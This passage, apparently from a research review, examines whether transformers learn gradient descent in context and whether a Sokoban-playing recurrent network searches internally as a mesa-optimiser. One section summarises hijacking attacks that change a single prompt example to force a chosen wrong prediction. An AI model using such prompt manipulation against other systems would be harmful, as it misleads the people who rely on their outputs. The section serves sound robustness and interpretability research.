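Training can also limit precision. Linear attention and a related architecture based on convolutions can multiply exactly, but ordinary training of such architectures stalled at an error of about $10^{-5}$, largely because of the randomness of small training batches. Liu and colleagues used a method that reduced this randomness to train three-layer versions to carry out a single gradient step, and repeating the trained step brought the error down to about $10^{-13}$. They had to show the networks the correct result of each step, because training on the answers alone did not produce gradient descent. The plateau at $10^{-8}$ is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm a transformer has learned, since training can stop short of full precision even when the architecture can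 express the algorithm. The failure on larger targets is better evidence because it concerns how the network's computation generalises.

### Attacks that work on one solver and not on another

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, compared algorithms using *hijacking* attacks, in which an adversary changes one or more examples in the prompt to make the network give a specific wrong answer. If two systems run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other.

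In the three-example prompt, a single gradient step with learning rate 1 predicts

$$\tfrac13\big[2y_1 + y_2 + 3y_3\big],$$

which is 2 for the original targets. Changing $y_1$ from 2 to 14 raises the prediction to 10. The same change makes least squares predict 15, so an attack aimed at 10 misses. Ridge regression with penalty 1 predicts about 9.4, close enough that the attack nearly works. Successful transfer therefore does not prove that two algorithms are the same, and a single failure may depend on the prompt.

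Anwar and colleagues proved that an adversary can force any answer from a trained linear layer by replacing one example. In experiments, larger GPT-2-style transformers were also vulnerable. But attacks on the linear layer did not work on these transformers, and attacks transferred poorly between the transformers and least squares. Anwar and colleagues concluded that, outside the training distribution, transformers work differently from both one-step gradient descent and least squares.

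Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random seed, although they transferred readily between small ones. Anwar and colleagues took this as evidence that the same architecture and training can produce different algorithms. The networks may instead all approximate one algorithm and differ in their errors. Attacks found by following a network's own gradients tend to exploit such errors, and they move the prompt into regions where training did not push the networks toward the same output. Either way, a result about one large trained network may not hold for another, at least on unusual prompts.

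Training on attacked prompts made the transformers more robust, even against attacks that changed more examples than the training attacks did. Least squares cannot gain this robustness. Its prediction is linear in the targets, so an attacker can produce any desired prediction by changing almost any one target by a large enough amount. A transformer that resists these attacks must therefore treat outliers differently from least squares.

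### Looking for a closed-form solver

Hagiwara built a closed-form solver by hand and then searched for it in trained networks, in two papers. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considered regression with one input $x$ and a constant term. The least-squares prediction for a test input $u$ is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x),$$

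where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages over the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. Linear attention can compute all of these except the division by $V$.

Layer normalisation performs the division, because it subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the vector is $(V, c, -c, -V)$ with a very small $c$, the standard deviation is about $V/\sqrt2$, so the second entry becomes about $\sqrt2\,c/V$. Hagiwara's construction has two layers with two heads each and only four dimensions per token. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes $C$ and $V$ and divides.

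Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 examples, using the least-squares prediction as the training target. To make the results easier to interpret, Hagiwara applied L1 regularisation to the input and output weights, but not the attention weights. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. If a network divides by $V$ as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer normalisation should rise and fall with $1/V$ across prompts.

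The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs and ranged from about zero to 0.73 in the others. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably used another method at least in part. Hagiwara reports similar results without the L1 penalty and concludes that networks of this size may learn several kinds of solver.

The construction in that paper is only approximate because the test token enters the averages. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, fixed this by masking the test token in the attention sums, and also restricted the L1 penalty to the output weights. Two of ten runs again had correlations above 0.9, and one of them, at 0.97, was the most accurate of the ten.

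Hagiwara examined that network in detail. Its output fitted the least-squares formula almost perfectly, as would the output of any network trained successfully on this target. Its interior matched the construction less closely. The construction holds the whole answer in one entry of the test token, but in the trained network that entry supplied the slope without the correct constant, and entries in the example tokens made up the difference. Some unwanted terms appeared in both places with opposite signs and cancelled. Hagiwara attributes these differences to the many ways a transformer can represent the same calculation and otherwise considers the construction confirmed. A more cautious reading is that the network probably uses layer normalisation to divide, as the construction does, but arranges the rest differently.

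The L1 penalty may have influenced this result. Hagiwara thinks it helped to concentrate the output in one entry per token, and describes it as unnatural and a possible source of bias. Since the construction also uses a single output entry, the penalty pushes the trained network to resemble it in this respect. The penalty does not act directly on the attention weights, so it is a less likely explanation for the division.

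The trained network's accuracy does not rule out gradient descent. Four steps at the best learning rate Hagiwara tried gave an average squared error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few to perform four steps. The problem is also unusually easy for gradient descent because, with the averages removed, only the slope remains to be fitted, so there are no steep and shallow directions to balance. Inputs with a larger variance would distinguish gradient descent from the closed formula. A learning rate tuned to remove the error in one step at the usual variance would triple it at four times that variance, while the formula would still be correct.

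### Which claims hold up

The claim that transformers solve regression by taking one plain gradient step per layer fails for networks with more than one layer. For linear networks that repeat one layer, there is good evidence for the more general claim that training produces an iterative optimiser, because GD++ matches both the predictions and the weights. When each layer has its own weights, the evidence that the network learns some kind of fast iterative solver is stronger than the evidence for any particular solver.

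For ordinary transformers, the claim should be limited to prompts like those in training. On these prompts, their predictions approach the ridge or least-squares answer over successive layers. The false pairs in the next-token experiments are also hard to explain without a solver of this kind. But the failure on larger targets rules out an exact solver that works at every scale. Hagiwara's runs and the attacks on different seeds also make it unlikely that all transformers learn the same procedure.

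The mesa-objective is less uncertain than the algorithm. Gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method and the closed formula all reduce the squared error on the examples, so researchers who disagree about which solver the network uses can still agree on what it minimises within the training range. That agreement does not extend to larger targets or hijacked prompts, where none of these solvers describes the network well.

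## Whether pretrained language models learn by internal gradient descent

Language models can use a list of examples followed by a question, even though little of the ordinary text they train on looks like that. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that they can even do regression from examples in a prompt, and says that the extent to which they do this by gradient descent is debated.

The evidence supports, in a limited form, the claim that a transformer trained on regression problems runs something like gradient descent on its examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this evidence does not carry over to language models trained on text. A regression-trained network is trained and tested on the same kind of task, always presented as pairs followed by a test input, whereas text has no such regular structure.

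The claims can also differ in which model gradient descent is supposed to train. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the transformer fits a small linear model that exists only in its activations. A much stronger hypothesis is that examples in a prompt affect the transformer as fine-tuning would, as if its own weights had been trained further on those examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that these gradients have little in common. The linear model's gradient is a one-line formula, while computing the transformer's requires backpropagating through every layer.

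### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, defended the fine-tuning hypothesis. They started from attention without the softmax. If $X$ holds the vectors of the question's tokens and $X'$ those of the examples' tokens, the output for a query $q$ is

$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q + W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}q = (W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}.$$

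Here $W_0$ is the matrix that attention would apply without any examples, so the examples act as a weight update. A gradient step on a linear layer has the same form, with errors in place of the values $W_Vx'_i$, so Dai and colleagues called these values "meta-gradients".

The identity holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that the update reduces a loss. In the regression construction the values are errors, but experiments are needed to establish whether this is also true of a language model.

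Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They compared prompting with up to 32 examples against fine-tuning on the same examples. To make the two procedures alike, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
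|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Changes to attention outputs (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention within the question (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the examples' tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

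The agreement on answers is the least informative of these results. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model got 92.7% of all questions right when prompted with examples, so it would make most of fine-tuning's corrections however it worked, and it made 91.8% of them. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% accuracy, barely above the 70.5% that the model managed without examples, and the measure ignores the many questions that only prompting got right.

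Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention by analogy with optimisers that average recent gradients. This raised average accuracy on six prompted tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The change also makes attention favour recent tokens, as they note, so it could help for reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

### Replies from 2023

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3B model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled all the output vectors to length one before subtracting them. Suppose $z$ is the output without examples, and $r$ and $r'$ are two random changes, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, each with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. The changed vectors have length $2\lVert z\rVert$, so after scaling the two differences are

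$$\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though the changes are unrelated. That is higher than either average in the 2022 results. Without the scaling, the average for the 1.3B model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also ran the comparison on an untrained network, which cannot have learned an optimiser. Across five datasets, the corrected similarity of attention outputs averages about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. On a corrected measure of attention weights, the trained network averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. They state that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but their figures support this only for attention outputs.

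Their more basic objection is that information flows in opposite directions in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. In fine-tuning, the update to each layer depends on gradients from the layers above it, but during a forward pass a layer can use only what the layers below have computed. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that avoids this conflict by updating each layer using the error in its own prediction of the next token. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and the modified method's larger updates may explain part of the gain. The regression construction does not have this information-flow problem, because each of its layers works on errors left by earlier layers.

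Shen and colleagues' main objection is that a language model's answers can change with the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples.

The prompted model's sensitivity to the order of its examples rules out whole-batch gradient descent but not gradient descent that takes one example at a time. Take the regression examples $(1,0)\to 2$, $(0,1)\to -1$ and $(1,1)\to 1$, the test input $(2,1)$, and steps from zero weights with learning rate 0.5. Single-example steps predict 2.25 in this order and 1.5 if the last two examples are swapped. Deutch and colleagues make the same point, and Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned one example at a time.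 Shen and colleagues included small-batch methods, which were also less sensitive to order than the prompted model. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the data, and the effect of order shrank as training went on, so their comparison is weak evidence about a single pass.

Their other structural argument is that constructed weights do not resemble real ones. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix, while the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This is evidence against the literal construction, but a change of coordinates can make sparse matrices dense without changing what the layer computes. A language model might also use only a few heads for such an algorithm.

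Shen and colleagues then compared outputs directly on four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, and measured how far the ten most probable next tokens agreed with those of the prompted model. Agreement was lower than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also learned more slowly:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
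|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB (inference between sentences) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (inference between sentences) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning on 512 examples performed about as well as prompting with a few, which is good evidence against the hypothesis that prompting works like ordinary fine-tuning. The token measure is weaker evidence, because fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training times also mostly disagreed with one another. Neither kind of fine-tuning reproduces a small model fitted inside the activations, so these results don't rule out that possibility. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) instead tries to create the resemblance, by making gradient descent on a model act more like learning from a prompt.

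### Signs of learning from errors

Errors drive gradient descent on a prediction loss, so researchers have looked for error signals in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in the prompt. They searched its activations for *temporal-difference errors*, the differences between the value an agent expected and the sum of the reward it received and the value it expects next. They found features that closely match these errors, and intervening on the features affected the model's estimates of how good each action was.

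This is the most direct evidence of an error-driven algorithm in a model trained on text. But temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent on a fixed loss, because its target depends partly on its own changing estimates.

Grammar provides indirect evidence for internal gradient descent. English speakers can say "gave the boy the ball" or "gave the ball to the boy", and hearing one form makes people more likely to use it. This priming is stronger when the verb usually takes the other form. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found this *inverse frequency effect* in language models as well. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that learning from errors would produce the effect, because a surprising sentence causes a larger update, while a lingering trace of the last sentence would not. But Bayesian inference, which needs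 no gradient steps, would also produce it, because surprising evidence changes beliefs more.

### Hidden Markov sequences

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for known algorithms in more detail in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (the first author is not the Dai of the 2022 paper). They used sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. The state might be the weather, for example, and the symbol whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the best possible prediction of the next symbol.

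They tested twelve pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 such processes, without fine-tuning, and compared them with four classes of algorithm:

- A *linear n-gram* predictor adds up a separate contribution from each of the last $n$ symbols. It learns its weights from the sequence so far, by gradient descent or ridge regression.
- A *non-linear n-gram* predictor learns a separate prediction for every combination of the last $n$ symbols. With four symbols and $n=4$ it has 256 combinations to learn, while the linear version has 16 inputs.
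- A *spectral* method counts single symbols, pairs and triples, and uses the counts to keep track of a belief about the hidden state.
- The *Baum-Welch* algorithm alternates between inferring the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities of the process.

The language models generally approached the best possible predictions as the sequence grew, but no algorithm matched the models on every process and length. Dai, Gao and colleagues excluded Baum-Welch because it did well on short sequences, where the language models were still improving gradually. They proved that transformers can express the other three classes. One construction performs gradient descent on a logistic regression over combinations of the last $n$ symbols, using a number of layers that grows with $\log n$.

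They then trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov process. The transformer's output weights closely matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This confirms that training can find such a predictor, but because there was only one process, the network could store it in its weights and didn't have to learn it from the prompt.

They trained probes on a pretrained model, Qwen-3-1.7B, to recover what each algorithm would compute. They then tested these quantities with interchange interventions, which swap them between sequences. In a process with slow changes and noisy symbols, a probe easily recovered the prediction based on the last symbol alone, but swapping that information had almost no effect. Swapping the linear n-gram prediction ($n=4$) had a stronger effect than swapping the last-symbol or spectral prediction. Consistent with this, the model's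 behaviour was close to the linear n-gram predictor by position 64, while the last-symbol and spectral predictors still lagged at position 4,096.

Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence supports the finite window better than the gradient descent. The n-gram weights in their internal tests come from the ridge regression formula, so the tests cannot show whether the model reaches such weights step by step. In the swapping tests, they swapped the algorithm's prediction, so a successful swap shows that the output depends on an earlier version of the answer, but not how the model produced that answer.

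If the model ran an optimiser internally, the weights would be that optimiser's running solution. A probe recovered them well in the early layers, worse in the middle and well again near the end. If each layer improved one estimate of the weights, recovery should get steadily better. However, a probe on early layers may be computing part of the answer itself.

### What a fair test needs

No experiment has yet shown or ruled out that a text-trained language model fits a small model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. A test that could settle this would start with a reference algorithm for the prompts language models actually receive. A regression construction receives each example as one vector, whereas a language model receives a review and its label as dozens of tokens, and its softmax attention cannot reach later tokens. The reference algorithm must therefore specify where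 the network gathers each example, which features the small model uses, and when it updates. One candidate is a small classifier that reads the vector just before each label and takes a gradient step when the label appears. This algorithm gives a specific prediction for each order of the examples, so researchers could test it by reordering the examples and checking whether the language model's outputs change as predicted.

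The rival explanations need equally definite predictions. One is copying, in which the model finds the most similar example and repeats its label. Suppose two examples have the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both with target 1, and the test input is $(0,1)$. Copying gives 1, while least squares and gradient descent run for enough steps both give 0, because the first feature already explains both targets. In text, two cue words could serve as the two features.

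Another rival explanation is task recognition, in which the examples only show which familiar task the user wants, and the model solves it with knowledge from training. Shen and colleagues suggest this as one reason a few examples in a prompt are so effective. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a related account, in which the context changes the model's beliefs about hidden concepts. Reversing the labels, so that good reviews count as negative, would distinguish a model that only recognises sentiment classification from one that fits the examples. A model that already has a concept of reversed labels could still pass without fitting the examples, so arbitrary rules that are unlikely to occur in text would be a harder test.

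*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) compares the squared errors of the language model TinyLlama-1.1B, one gradient step and GD++ on regression tasks. Such comparisons would not settle whether pretrained language models learn by internal gradient descent. Researchers would have to intervene on the model that the language model supposedly fits to its prompt, rather than on the latest answer. If they replaced this supposed classifier with one from another prompt, the language model's answers to many new questions should change to match the replacement's predictions. The same swap in an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone.

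## Search and planning in trained networks

A regression solver improves a few numbers and outputs a prediction, whereas the learned optimisers that worried Hubinger and colleagues compare possible courses of action and choose one. Researchers have looked for this kind of search in networks that solve puzzles, mazes and path-finding problems, and in one that plays chess. A hand-built search is easy to write for a grid and gives a standard for judging their findings.

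### Breadth-first search as a convolution

On a grid, breadth-first search spreads from the start like a wave, one square at a time. A *convolution* can carry out each step, because it applies the same small table of weights, the *kernel*, around every square. Let $r_t$ be a grid with a 1 on every square that the search has reached after $t$ steps and a 0 elsewhere, and let $w$ have a 1 on every wall. One layer computes

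$$z = K * r_t - 5w,\qquad r_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1),\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel counts the marks on a square and its four neighbours. This count is at most 5, so the term $5w$ keeps the value at every wall at or below zero. The difference between the two ReLUs turns any value from 1 to 5 into 1 and anything at or below zero into 0. A free square therefore gets a mark as soon as one of its neighbours has one, and a wall never gets a mark.

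Suppose a 3-by-3 grid has a wall in the centre, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The numbers show how many layers the search needs to mark each square:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&\blacksquare&3\\2&3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The fourth layer marks the goal, so a network with only three layers leaves it unmarked, and its final grid would look the same if the goal square were a wall. A network with $L$ layers can find only routes of up to $L$ steps. On an 8-by-8 grid, an unobstructed route between opposite corners takes 14 steps, and a corridor that snakes through the grid can take 34.

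A second wave that starts at the goal raises this limit. In the example, the two waves meet after two layers, in the top right and bottom left corners, so $L$ layers are enough for routes of $2L$ steps. A recurrent network can also repeat a single layer as many times as necessary.

The marks show that a route exists but not which way to go. But if the wave starts at the goal, the number on each square is its distance from the goal, and an agent can step to any neighbour with a smaller number. Right and down are equally good first moves in the example, so the agent also needs a rule for breaking ties.

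### A network that learned to play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in the studies below have four boxes on a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. An exact breadth-first search would have to treat each arrangement of the boxes and the player as a separate position, and a board of this size with no interior walls allows about 38 million arrangements. A wave spreading over the 64 squares can find a route for one box while the others stay in place, but it cannot determine the order in which to move the boxes.

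Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on this game by *model-free* reinforcement learning. This method adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns, without giving it a model of how the game responds to moves. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, contains no planning routine either. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Three convolutional layers with a memory then process the grid in three rounds, called *ticks*, before every move, using the same weights each time. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network has nine layers of computation per move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next. A small perceptron turns the final state into a move.

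After a billion moves of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and three networks with architectures modelled on planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC also handled levels with more boxes than it had seen in training, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven boxes. When Guez and colleagues forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten moves at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, whereas a network that chose its moves from a fixed set of reactions would not benefit from the delay.

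Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such behaviour rather than by what happens inside the network, so their results left open whether the DRC compares plans or relies on heuristics that improve with time.

### Finding the plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and looked for plans inside it. They distinguish a *plan*, a sequence of future actions, from a *search*, which produces several partial or complete plans, evaluates them and selects the best.

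Their main tool was a linear probe that uses the network's state at one square to predict which way the network will next push a box off that square. The probe had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, of 86.4%, and it could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its state so that the probe would read a different direction. The box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The change often failed when the new direction led to an obvious dead end, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate to 82.5%. A similar probe for the player's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3%, but changes based on it succeeded only 20.7% of the time by the same measure.

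Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar plans in another copy of the network. To check whether the probes were working out the plans themselves, they gave probes of the same kind the raw board instead of the network's state, and these probes did far worse.

They also built levels with a short route and a longer one, and added vectors from the probes to the network's state to make it choose the longer route. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar length. These levels were simple, with only two sensible plans, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tested individual moves on difficult standard levels.

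Both groups found that plans improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, which added 15 ticks, the plans they decoded predicted its later moves increasingly accurately. In pictures of the plans, the network appeared to search by extending several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

The network also gets more ticks without help. It often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan grows by 2.03 squares per move during these circles, compared with 1.37 at the same stage of other levels. Six forced pauses at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When training penalised a "do nothing" move less, the network replaced many circles with pauses. The circling therefore seems to give the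 network more computing time, which a wave that advances layer by layer would need.

A probe can also read a plan from a network that does not search repeatedly. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to find plans in a convolutional network without memory, with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network computes its plan from scratch at every move, and the plan does not improve as the level goes on. Researchers therefore had to examine the DRC's weights to find out how it builds its plans.

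### Reading the search from the weights

The DRC's state has 96 *channels*, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines all of them and finds that many are maps of future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network will push a box right from there. The paper calls 59 channels *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight show where targets and other objects are, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

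If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing that of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the value a channel carries over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current board and the remaining channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Zeroing a random selection of 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

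They also edited the channels directly to make the network take a different action, and counted a success if any of the alternatives worked:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
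| Earlier probe for the player | 20.7% |

The highest figures are the weakest evidence of planning, because the perceptron that picks the move reads those channels directly. The 88.1% figure is better evidence, because the box and agent channels represent moves that may be far in the future. The agent channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

The plans start at recognisable objects. The encoder's weights produce short path segments next to boxes, targets and the player, and *plan extension kernels* in the recurrent layers then lengthen them. In idealised form, and leaving out constants and the layers' gates, the extension works as follows for pushes to the right. Let $R(s)$ and $D(s)$ be the strengths of the plans to push a box right or down from square $s$. The kernels add to $R(s)$

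$$\text{forwards: } a\,R(s_{\text{left}})+b\,D(s_{\text{above}}),\qquad \text{backwards: } a\,R(s_{\text{right}})+b\,D(s_{\text{right}}),$$

with $a>b>0$. The forward terms continue a route: a box that arrives at $s$ from the left or from above can go on to the right. The backward terms build a route from its end: if the plan already contains a push from the square to the right of $s$, then a push to the right from $s$ brings the box there. Straight routes get more support than turns because $a$ is larger than $b$.

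Averaged over many channels, the trained kernels show the forward and backward patterns. Most of the individual kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues display have the same pattern, but shifted by a square or with one or two extra squares. They compared the patterns by eye, which is a looser test than von Oswald and colleagues' averaging of trained and hand-built weights. But the kernels do encode where each push moves a box, so the network learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

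The DRC and the hand-built wave both advance by one square per convolution, because a 3-by-3 kernel cannot reach further. When the wave meets a wall, it leaves the wall unmarked and continues elsewhere, whereas the DRC puts negative values on walls, and its extension kernels spread these values back along the path that led there. This weakens the path, and an alternative from an earlier fork can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this pruning as a form of backtracking.

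In one 20-by-20 level, a route from the target ran into a wall and the network switched to another branch. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew a plan straight through the wall. They then took cases from 512 levels, choosing those where a neighbouring negative value had preceded a sharp drop in the plan, and made the same change. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future and 48.9% for those that hold near-future moves. The researchers suggest the second figure is lower because negative values serve other purposes in the near-future channels.

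One of these purposes is to choose between routes. If a box could go right and then down or down and then right, as in the 3-by-3 example, the hand-built wave needs an extra rule to break the tie. In the DRC, channels for different directions subtract from one another at the same square, so the strongest soon suppresses the rest. On a level with two equally good routes, this *winner-takes-all* mechanism selected one within two moves. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

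The mechanism works only among the short-term channels. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the later push until the first is finished.

### Where the wave fades

The DRC fails on some levels that a true breadth-first search would solve. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on levels where boxes must travel through long zigzag corridors. The network's original perceptron accepts only boards of the training size, so they replaced it with a simple readout. The network solved every zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but none of the larger ones, however much thinking time they gave it.

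More layers would have let the hand-built wave handle longer paths, because its last operation resets every mark to 1. The trained network's signal, however, weakens as a path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. This is unusually good evidence for their explanation, because they used the explanation to decide which weights to change, and the change improved behaviour on levels far outside the training range. The signal still faded on much larger levels, and with a larger factor the plan could get stuck in a loop. The repeated step therefore has the general form of a search, but training tuned its strength to small boards.

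Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the channels of four more networks from other training runs. They found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most. This replicates the mechanism in outline, because the automatic labels agreed only moderately well with the labels the researchers had assigned by hand in the first network. In that network, the winner-takes-all pattern formed within 19 million moves, less than 1% of training.

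### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that the DRC is one. They contrast it with von Oswald and colleagues' transformers, which they say optimise a regression loss without behaving as agents.

The DRC fits most of the four-part definition of an internal optimiser well. It holds several candidate routes, revises them by a repeated rule, and chooses its moves based on the result. It also recovers from some disturbances. When researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on it, it usually formed a better one.

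It is doubtful whether the strengths the network gives to routes count as a score. Targets contribute positive values and walls contribute negative ones, the kernels spread both along each route, and the network picks the strongest route. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these strengths to a value function, which estimates the future reward of a choice. They acknowledge that the resemblance is imperfect, because the strengths leave out the training reward's penalty for each move and the winner-takes-all weights favour some directions over others for no good reason. In their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say that they can identify "sort of a value function", but still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

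In 2024, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded with low confidence that the DRC probably does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The later work identified rival routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them, but it did not identify a number that predicts how good a whole solution would be.

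The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to leave one box and turn to another, and slight changes to an obstacle or to the player's position sometimes change the plan in ways that do not match the best solution. Much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in choosing the order of the boxes, which a wave over squares cannot do. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than theirs, that the DRC contains a mesa-optimiser for routes because it searches for routes and selects among them. It remains unclear whether the whole agent chooses its actions by optimising some objective over complete solutions.

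The result also partly supports Hobbhahn and Peigné's prediction that networks trained on such tasks will not rediscover algorithms people use. The DRC uses a textbook method, search from both ends with pruning, but as they expected, it combines this with preferences for straight lines and with heuristics that nobody has explained.

### Mazes, trees, graphs and chess

Transformers usually receive a maze as a list of connections instead of a picture, so they have to infer which squares are neighbours. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on mazes without forks and a larger one, with about 9.6 million parameters, on mazes with forks. Each model had to write out the shortest path square by square.

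Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for components of a search algorithm in the models, but did not compare the models with one. In the larger model, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from the vector of a single token, and worked best at the second layer. In the small model, one attention head mainly attended to squares that an open passage connects to the current one. The kernel and the wall term supply this information in the hand-built search. The evidence is correlational, and they left interventions to future work.

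The larger model's mistakes do not look like those of a clean search. On new 6-by-6 mazes with forks, its path ended at the target 99.2% of the time but was exactly right only 82.4% of the time, and many wrong paths went through walls. On 7-by-7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, it reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.3% of its paths were correct. A hand-built wave uses the same kernel on a grid of any size and never crosses a wall. On the 6-by-6 mazes, the model chose the first direction correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a random later step when it was given the correct path so far. This gap would be unexpected if the model had found the whole route before it began to write.

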